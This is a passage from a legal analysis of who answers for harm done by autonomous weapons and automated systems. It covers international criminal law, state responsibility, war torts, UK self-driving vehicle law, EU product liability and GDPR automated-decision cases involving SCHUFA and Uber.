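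Suppose the officer has read a report that refugees are in some of the trucks, thinks there is perhaps a one-in-five chance of hitting them, and launches anyway. On the ICC's current reading, the officer is not guilty, because a one-in-five chance is far from virtual certainty. A court that follows the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict the officer of wilfully making civilians the object of attack, if it also accepts that an indiscriminate attack can count as an attack on civilians. It could not easily convict under the protocol's rule on excessive harm, which expressly requires knowledge. Even the tribunal's lower standard may catch few people. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article by Bo, which concludes that most cases in which humans and machines work together would not meet that standard, partly because autonomy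 changes what the people involved can perceive and understand about the risk.

If half the trucks carry refugees, a munition that destroys one truck has an even chance of killing refugees. If the officer launches ten munitions and each selects its truck independently, the chance that at least one hits refugees is above 99.9 per cent. The officer then knows that civilians will die, though not in which strike. A court would have to decide whether to assess each launch or the whole operation, and Article 30 does not directly settle the question. The choice could matter a great deal for weapons that armies use in large numbers.

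*The officer saw no risk.* Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. An officer who checked everything and had no reason to expect refugees is not guilty of either crime, and neither is an officer who left the report about refugees unread on the desk. The careless officer may have broken the duty to take precautions and may face military discipline or a charge under national law. Moral blame is a separate question. Crootof gives the general rule that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly.

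The officer's state of mind can also change during the two-hour mission. Suppose a surveillance drone shows children in a truck just as the munition turns towards it, and the officer could call the munition off but does nothing. Bo's 2022 article examines a similar case, in which a weapon set to attack tanks goes after a bus full of civilians and its operator fails to stop it. Both treaties describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as launching or directing. Most national legal systems allow a conviction for failing to act when the accused had a duty to do so, and Article 86 of the protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no equivalent general rule because its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what follows from the deletion. Even where the law punishes omissions, the accused must have been able to act. An officer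 who could not recall the munition, or had only half a second to do so, has a good defence.

### Whether the commander can answer instead

If the officer escapes conviction, a prosecutor might turn to the commander who approved the mission, starting with the ordinary rules. A commander who knew about the refugees, hid the report and told the officer to launch could be guilty of committing the crime through another person, which Article 25 allows even if the officer is innocent.

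Command responsibility covers commanders who failed to act. It makes them criminally responsible for crimes that their subordinates committed. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and control, committed a crime that the court can try;
2. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to;
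3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation;
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

"Should have known" is a lower standard than the one that applies to the officer. If the officer wanted the refugees dead, a commander who should have noticed but didn't could go to prison. A minister or other civilian superior has more protection, because the prosecutor must prove that they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Some scholars already criticise the doctrine for punishing superiors more heavily than their own failures deserve.

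On the ICC's reading, an officer who took a risk or failed to notice one has committed no crime, so there is nothing for which the commander can answer under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. This holds even if the commander was also careless, for example by sending out an untrained officer with a badly tested weapon. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is a little wider. It covers a superior who failed to prevent a subordinate's "breach" and provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility", so it could at least support disciplinary action against a commander whose officer neglected precautions.

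Some lawyers therefore propose to treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue this for autonomous software that attacks computer networks. They point out that soldiers make independent decisions but remain subordinates because they work within a system of orders, training, supervision and correction. Autonomous cyber weapons operate within a similar system, although commanders control them by technical means. On this view, the relationship between commander and weapon "resembles and replicates" the one between commander and soldier.

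Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between an autonomous weapon and a soldier under command. Commanders restrict where and when all kinds of weapons are used and withdraw them from battle, but that doesn't make an ordinary missile a subordinate. The signs of effective control that ICC judges listed in the Bemba case included powers to promote, discipline and investigate members of a force, which make sense only for people. Training a soldier also presupposes common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment gives the soldier a reason to obey, whereas a munition has no morality and cannot fear punishment.

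Spadaro's decisive objection is that command responsibility requires a completed crime, including its mental element, by someone whom a court could punish. A machine cannot have the required intent or knowledge, so even if a court called the munition a subordinate, there would be no crime for which the commander could answer. States could amend Article 28 to cover harm done by machines, but this would create a new offence of failing to control a weapon, and calling it that would be clearer.

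### Using command as a model for control

Command responsibility might still be useful for deciding how much control the law should require before an attack. The American military lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), proposes to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders train their forces, set limits on an operation and investigate when something goes wrong, but they do not approve every shot their soldiers fire. Miller would therefore require that a commander be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to the troops, limit at least where and when the weapon operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

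Miller considers an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. On an open road far from any town, limits on where and when the weapon operates may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to a town, the commander may need to bar the weapon from attacking hospitals and crowded districts. Inside the town, if the weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, a human may have to supervise or approve each attack. If the enemy jams the radio link used for supervision, the weapon should stop attacking unless the commander has already decided that it can lawfully continue alone.

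This is more definite than the UN's formula of context-appropriate human judgement and control, because it ties the required level of control to a measured error rate and the density of civilians. It would also let a court in the truck case examine, for example, whether the commander knew how often the profile misidentified other vehicles as military trucks. However, the profile correctly identified the truck in that case. The commander would also have needed to know that the munition could not detect who was inside.

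Critics of autonomous weapons say they create a loophole, because a commander cannot be liable for an error that nobody could foresee. Miller replies that an error is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. A satellite-guided bomb can also go astray and kill civilians, which would probably not be a violation if the commander and pilot reasonably relied on its guidance. The commander must then find out what happened and try to prevent it from happening again, and could face criminal liability for continuing to use the bombs without doing so.

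That answer is only partly convincing. Greipl explains that systems that learn from data can behave in ways that even their programmers cannot predict precisely, and that they become less predictable when battlefield conditions differ from those in training. The second accident may therefore have little in common with the first. An investigation may also fail to find the cause. Miller accepts this and concludes that such weapons will probably need software whose reasoning investigators can review, a property that the UN text of September 2026 no longer mentions. Without such software, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

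A commander who keeps using a weapon after one accident knows of a risk, but that knowledge is not enough for criminal liability at the ICC. Command responsibility does not provide another basis for liability, because on Miller's own account the first accident was probably not a violation. If no subordinate has committed a crime, failing to investigate may breach the commander's duties without making the commander a war criminal.

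### What a binding control requirement would add

A treaty could require every attack with an autonomous weapon to have a limited area and duration, a means of recall, and an operator who knows the weapon's error rate. A prosecutor or military investigator could then prove many breaches from orders, training records and the weapon's settings, which would be easier than establishing what the officer was thinking.

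Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that this would add as much as its supporters expect. The law of armed conflict requires weapons and methods to comply with its existing rules, but it does not explicitly require human control. Trabucco finds that part of Article 36's original 2013 proposal, the demand that attackers have enough information about the target and its surroundings, repeats a duty they already have. That is true of the general duty to take precautions, but a treaty could make the duty easier to enforce by specifying what an officer must know about an autonomous weapon in particular.

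Breaking a treaty rule that requires human control would not in itself be a war crime unless the rule carried its own criminal penalty. Attackers already have a duty to take precautions, which includes suspending an attack they expect to be unlawful. As Bo's 2022 article notes, neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes a breach of that duty a crime. Likewise, an officer who launched an autonomous weapon with no means of recalling it would have broken the treaty, but would be guilty of a war crime only if the prosecutor could also prove one of the existing offences.

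The requirement could help to prove those offences indirectly. An officer who had to study the profile's error rate before launching would find it harder to claim ignorance of the danger. A duty to watch the munition and stop it when necessary would strengthen the case for punishing an officer who did nothing, and a mandatory means of recall would show that the officer could have acted. None of this would change the ICC's position on recklessness. The court would still have to acquit even if better records showed beyond doubt that the officer saw a one-in-five risk.

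States could also create a new crime of using an autonomous weapon without the required control. The Rome Statute already punishes using certain weapons, including poison and, since an amendment adopted in 2017, lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Greipl points out that unpredictable systems cause fewer difficulties for crimes defined only by conduct, because the prosecutor need not prove that the accused foresaw a particular result. An officer who deliberately launched a munition, knowing that nobody could recall it, would have the necessary intent and knowledge. Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", so States could also set a lower mental standard for the new crime. But the conviction would be for using the weapon without proper control, and the deaths in the truck would at most affect the sentence.

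A control requirement could also protect the accused. *Humanity in War* describes an operator who approves an attack under extreme time pressure, relying on information that a machine has already filtered. The operator may meet the ordinary tests of causation and intent despite having had little real ability to decide otherwise. The article would make effective control a further condition of guilt, so that courts convict the last human involved only when appropriate. A lack of control would then be a reason to acquit, whereas campaigners usually present human control as a way to find somebody responsible. It would also be harder for an army to blame operators for the result if it gave them only three seconds to decide.

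### The argument over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that fully autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. Spadaro cites the report as an example of the claim that it may be difficult or impossible to hold an individual criminally responsible for breaches committed with highly autonomous weapons. The analysis above supports much of this claim. The machine cannot stand trial, the engineer did not mean to help with a crime, the officer neither wanted the deaths nor knew they would happen, and the commander cannot answer for a crime that nobody committed. Although no individual is guilty, the state may still have to pay compensation.

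The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that responsibility gaps already exist without autonomous weapons, an argument that Bo's 2025 article reports in detail and answers. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless they suspected that it might fail. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal either. Heller argues that a gap matters only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. Heller expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately, and so to make fewer mistakes for which nobody can be held responsible.

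Whether the gap grows depends on the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose human soldiers wrongly kill civilians in ten of every thousand strikes, and a court could convict someone for four of those ten. Suppose autonomous weapons reduce the total to seven, but nobody involved had a guilty state of mind in any of them. Civilians are safer, but the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody can be convicted has risen from six to seven. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths would prefer the machines, while someone who thinks victims are owed a trial might not. These figures are invented, and Bo doubts anyone could supply real ones, because militaries keep much of the relevant information secret and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

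Bo accepts that a gap already exists but does not think states should tolerate it. Many people contribute to a strike, and each can blame poor intelligence or somebody else's estimate. AI adds programmers, people who label training data and the software itself to the list. Bo also warns that courts might respond by convicting whoever is nearest. In some aviation accidents, investigators and the public kept focusing on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying.

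Heller's reply works best for the officer who took every reasonable precaution and had no warning about the refugees, because criminal law has good reason to acquit that person whatever weapon they used. It works less well for the officer who saw the risk and launched anyway, because that officer made a choice the ICC could not punish. Bo expects such cases to become more important as humans move from attacking targets themselves to supervising machines, because a supervisor's typical fault is to ignore a danger or fail to intervene. Under the ICC's current reading of Article 30, a prosecutor would have to show that the supervisor was virtually certain civilians would die.

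## How law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault

The International Criminal Court could not convict an officer who saw a one-in-five chance of killing refugees and launched anyway. The families of the dead might still receive compensation, because the law can decide in advance who pays for a certain kind of harm. In California, for example, a dog's owner is liable for its bites simply because they own it. Rules like this attach liability to a role, such as owner, insurer, manufacturer or state. A court must establish who held the role and whether the rule covers the harm, but it doesn't need to decide who controlled the system or who deserves blame.

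These rules differ in how much a victim must still prove. The dog-bite rule requires little more than proof of the bite. Others require proof that a product was defective or that a government broke the law, but an automated decision can cause harm even when neither is true.

### The state's duty to repair

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of states. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal that has applied the articles to AI weapons, describes this responsibility as the legal relations that arise when a state breaches an international obligation. A state owes reparation if the law attributes conduct to it and that conduct breaches such an obligation.

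Attributing an army's conduct to its state is easy, because an army is an organ of the state and Article 4 treats an organ's conduct as the state's own. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that this holds whether a human or a machine carried out the action. It therefore makes no difference in the invented truck case that the munition selected the target. Attribution is harder if the state gave the munition to a militia. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, required "effective control" over such a group. Nayak and colleagues note that even financing and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning its operation was not enough.

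Breach is harder to show. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat identifying the breach as a separate problem. State responsibility has no general requirement of intent or negligence, but a state's duties often include a standard of care. An officer who took every feasible precaution has probably broken no rule, even if refugees died, and if no rule was broken, the state owes nothing.

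The state is probably responsible if the officer neglected precautions by leaving the report about refugees unread. It may also be responsible for the officer who saw the one-in-five risk, if a feasible check would have removed that risk or the expected harm was excessive. State responsibility therefore covers many of the cases that criminal law does not, without anyone having to prove what the officer was thinking.

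Reparation can take three forms: restoring what was lost, paying compensation, and what the articles call satisfaction, such as admitting the breach or apologising. In war, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I says that a party that violates the rules shall, "if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". It also makes that party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This includes the acts of an officer who launches a munition, even if the government argues that the munition itself is not a member of its forces. States outside the protocol, including the United States, have accepted a nearly identical rule in the Hague Convention of 1907.

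### War torts

Rebecca Crootof's proposal of "war torts" deals with the remaining case, that of the careful officer. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as causing a collision by careless driving. In the 2016 article *War Torts*, Crootof imagines an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that tort law exists to deal with injuries that nobody intended. The Industrial Revolution encouraged the growth of modern tort law, and autonomous weapons might lead states to recognise an international version.

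Crootof widened the proposal in 2022, in a second article also called *War Torts*. States would pay for civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Under this proposal, the state would compensate the families in every version of the truck case. A tribunal would have to establish that the munition killed these people and that they were civilians, but it would not have to examine the officer's precautions. Crootof expects the cost to give states a reason to reduce civilian harm even when an attack is lawful.

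States have accepted liability without fault for a dangerous technology before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. Similar liability would cost states more in war, because satellites rarely hit anyone but armies expect to harm civilians in most wars. A country defending itself against an invasion would also owe money for civilians killed in its lawful strikes. Its government might consider that unjust, since the invader started the war. Limiting war torts to autonomous weapons would reduce the amount owed, but would treat victims' families differently depending on whether a human aimed the weapon.

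### Why victims seldom collect

In September 2009 a German colonel in northern Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. He believed that only insurgents were nearby, but the bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the criminal case because of that belief. Relatives sued for compensation, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims. It held that German law on the liability of officials did not cover combat operations abroad, and that the colonel had in any case breached no duty. The government paid families 5,000 dollars each as aid, without accepting that it owed them anything.

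The relatives had at least reached a court of the state that ordered the strike. A victim who sues at home usually faces state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's official acts. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany for atrocities in the Second World War, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany kept its immunity for the acts of its armed forces, however serious the violations. In the United States, the statute that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims arising from combat in wartime.

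A post on the website Rethinking SLIC considers another option, a claim before the International Court of Justice. Only states can bring such claims, and both states must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Courts have also tended to read Article 91 as a duty that states owe each other, so the refugees' families would depend on a government willing to take up their case, and a government might be unwilling if the refugees had fled its own army.

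Suing the manufacturer is no easier. Human Rights Watch lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. An American contractor, for example, can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants and finished paying in 2022. The money came from Iraq's oil revenue. The Security Council could demand a share of it because Iraq had lost the war. A war tort would need a comparable source of money and a body to hear claims. Without them, families would have a right to payment that they could not enforce.

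### Britain's replacement for the driver

Unlike the law of war, British law on self-driving vehicles has a regulator, compulsory insurance and courts that victims can reach. If a car driving itself runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg while its owner reads a book in the driving seat, three sets of rules apply.

*Automated vehicles*, Part 1 of the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (as it stood in 2022), requires the insurer to pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist, for example, must show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as a manufacturer. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the insurer pays correspondingly less. To divide the cost, the statute treats the vehicle's behaviour as though it were the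 insurer's fault.

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who is in a position to control an authorised vehicle while it drives itself is a "user-in-charge", and commits no offence arising from the way it drives. This immunity can end if the vehicle signals the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. It does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it has no authorisation, or who abandons it in an illegal parking place. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car.

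The third concerns the company. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which has the money and competence to keep it safe and is named on a public register. The vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, with a human in control. When applying this test, the regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. The 2024 Act thus removes the mental element on which many war crimes charges would fail. After an infraction, the government can order the company to change its vehicles, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can withdraw the authorisation.

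So the owner loses criminal liability for the driving, and the company takes on a regulatory liability instead. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report that recommended the scheme, explains that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to perform it. Once their attention has wandered, they have little ability to respond, so the commissions concluded that the law should not hold them accountable for failing to notice problems. The commissions wanted investigations of serious collisions to focus more on learning lessons than on allocating fault, and even the company would not be fined automatically.

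The British statute is the strongest case of a legal definition that settles responsibility. Under its definition, a vehicle travels autonomously when no human is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. Meaningful human control requires a human to be in control, whereas the statute makes a company liable because no human is. If Parliament had required the owner to watch the road, a court would have had to decide after each crash whether a person with half a second to react was really in control.

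The parties may still dispute whether the system was on, or whether the owner had received a proper demand to take over. Lightwood (2025), in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, told Parliament that insurers would need timestamped data from the vehicle to work out who was liable. When a car has nobody ready to drive, a separate licensed company oversees the journey. The manufacturer escapes sanctions for an infraction if that company's breach of its own duties wholly caused it. These questions are narrower than who was in control, and most of them can be answered from records.

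The scheme is still untested. An annotated text from the UK Parliament (2024) shows that the owner's immunity was not in force when the Act became law, and the law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies hoped to start driverless passenger services in London later in the year, and that none had yet launched in Europe. The government's draft safety standard requires vehicles to match a careful and competent human driver. The UK government's consultation on the standard, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says it is unrealistic to expect no collisions, so the rules on payment will matter even if the cars are as safe as the government hopes.

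Suppose the owner looks up from the book, sees the cyclist in plenty of time and does nothing, just to see whether the car will stop. If the car has not issued a demand for the owner to take over, the owner seems to have committed no driving offence, though most people would still blame the owner. Parliament probably could not have covered this case without bringing back the duty to watch the road.

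### Defective products and the autonomy defence

The European Union has a broader rule for products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for damage that defective products cause to people. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Countries implement the directive through their own laws.

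The directive counts software as a product. Under the recitals of the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this should apply whether the software is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product counts as its manufacturer. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system after its sale, the law treats the modified version as newly placed on the market at that moment. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the system's condition when it was first sold.

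A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer also has defences. One, set out in the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may depart from this defence in some cases. It might cover an AI system that fails in a way no test could have revealed, which would leave the victim to bear the loss.

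The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving such losses with the customer. The directive would also do little for someone whose benefits stop because software flagged their claim as fraudulent, unless the decision made them ill.

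A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of these people. It would have kept a company's fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove what that fault had caused. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes members of the European Parliament as split over whether to revive such rules.

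California took a narrower step in 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. This resembles the UN draft's principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but it applies in ordinary lawsuits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada tried this kind of argument, claiming that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

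The Californian rule removes an excuse without making anyone liable. If a warehouse robot runs over a visitor, the warehouse cannot defend itself by saying that the robot chose its own route. The visitor must still show that the warehouse was negligent or that some other ground of liability applies, and the statute preserves defences about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company might therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the robot's choice. Blycha and colleagues respond that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. Anyone who knows that AI agents sometimes take unauthorised actions can foresee harm of that kind.

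California could have gone further and made whoever deploys an AI agent liable without fault. Blycha and colleagues call this an open legal question. They warn that companies might avoid using agents altogether if they had no practical way to manage or insure against that liability. Britain's compulsory motor insurance shows one way to address the problem, but insurers have very little experience with AI agents, compared with a century of experience with car crashes.

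### Whether paying is enough

Human Rights Watch considered a no-fault compensation scheme for fully autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* and found it inadequate. It doubted that many governments would agree to one. It also argued that compensating victims differs from holding someone responsible, which attaches moral blame, deters future harm and recognises that the victims were wronged. An insurer's payment to the cyclist does none of these things, and neither would a war tort payment for a lawful strike, because the state would be paying for something it was allowed to do.

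A related worry is that people will treat liability as a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. A commander might likewise come to treat dead civilians as an expense, especially as the treasury would pay. The analogy is loose, though, because the fine was small and parents had no reason to fear prosecution or disgrace for being late.

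How much a payment deters depends on its size, and token payments give armies little financial reason to take more care. In an invented example, an extra surveillance flight before each strike costs 20,000 dollars and prevents three civilian deaths in every twenty strikes. Twenty flights cost 400,000 dollars. If the state pays 5,000 dollars per death, the amount Germany paid each family, the flights save it only 15,000 dollars in payments. At 200,000 dollars per death, they save 600,000 dollars, and a government that cared only about money would order them.

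Defenders of liability without fault can reply that most victims would otherwise receive nothing. A family that has lost its only earner needs money within weeks, whereas a trial may take years and, if the officer was careful, should end in acquittal. Crootof also intends war torts to overlap with war crimes, so paying compensation would not rule out prosecution. The law may also deter harm better when it targets an organisation, because a company that changes its software can prevent the same crash in every car it has authorised, while punishing a driver makes only one person more careful.

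The British statute suggests that a legislature can provide for both payment and punishment. A company commits an offence if it withholds required safety information or gives false information, unless it took all reasonable precautions. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, an individual responsible for the offence can go to prison for up to 14 years. The victim receives compensation whether or not anyone is punished. Armies could do the same, paying automatically for civilian deaths and punishing officers who hide what they know about a weapon's errors.

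Payment without a finding of fault is a weaker remedy for people who want something other than money. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, one of them a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda. A Yemeni security official later gave the family 100,000 dollars in cash and said that it came from the United States. Jaber still sued the American government, seeking no money, only a declaration that the strike had been unlawful. He offered to drop the suit in return for an apology. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that the decision to strike was a political question that judges could not review.

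## Laws that require a human in civilian decisions

People who lose a job or a loan because of software may want an explanation or a review by a person as well as money. In the European Union, they may have a right to both the explanation and the review under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. Diplomats are still arguing over how much control a human must have over a weapon, but judges and regulators have already had to decide whether a human did enough in a civilian decision. Two Dutch courts gave opposite answers about the same company.

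### What Article 22 requires

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them about as significantly. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

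If all three conditions hold, the law prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court called the article a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody affected has objected.

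Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose software recommends refusing a loan. Article 22 applies if the bank sends out the refusal automatically, but not if an employee studies the file and agrees, even though the applicant gets the same refusal and the software may have made the same mistake. A bank can therefore avoid the prohibition by adding a person to the process, and it spends the least if that person does very little.

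European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they finished in 2018. As Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the authorities count a decision as solely automated unless a human intervenes meaningfully. The intervention must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

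The CJEU's case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

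If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied making a decision, and the lender that made the decision would generally not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU avoided this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is low.

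The judges treated the score from the agency's computer as the decision, so they did not have to examine how carefully bank staff review applications. No human took part in producing the score, and the legal duties therefore fell on the agency. SCHUFA would struggle to use the exception for contracts between an organisation and the person it scores, because its contracts are with lenders. That leaves explicit consent or a law that authorises scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether the German law on credit scores met the requirements for such a law, and the CJEU left that court to check.

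Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the holding rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks had ignored the score in a third of cases, the same calculation might have fallen outside Article 22. Mondaq asks what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the judgment gives no percentage.

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian arm of Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced the result, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. It suggested that an agency might explain how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. An agency that claims trade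 secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Whether Uber's reviewers did anything

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. The company said its software only flagged suspicious activity for a specialist team to investigate, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, an Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that humans had intervened meaningfully.

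The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers had had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to be heard. The review team worked in Kraków, and the court had no example of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions were therefore solely automated, according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' lawyer.

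Both courts considered Uber's rule that two employees must agree. The district court relied on Uber's description of the process, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. Under the appeal court's approach, a company that keeps no record of its reviews will probably lose, even if its reviewers were conscientious.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused to give information to three of the four drivers. Metikoš adds that in these cases the court required an explanation of the factors considered and their approximate weight, complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The court did not need to decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

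The Dutch court also held that this right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. If Uber's reviewers had spent an hour on each file, the drivers would have lost their right to learn how the fraud score worked. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final choice, and prefers the broader view that the Austrian regulator took in 2020.

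On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the second-largest fine issued under the GDPR, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed.

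Another claim against Uber would apply Article 22 much more broadly. In a document published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks the article by automatically setting each driver's pay and allocating rides. No human could review every fare while a passenger waits, so if the foundation is right that these decisions are prohibited, Uber would have to change how it sets pay or rely on an exception, such as necessity for the contract. The foundation says no exception applies.

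In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article and allowing a company to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the law away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The current wording applies until they and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

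### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

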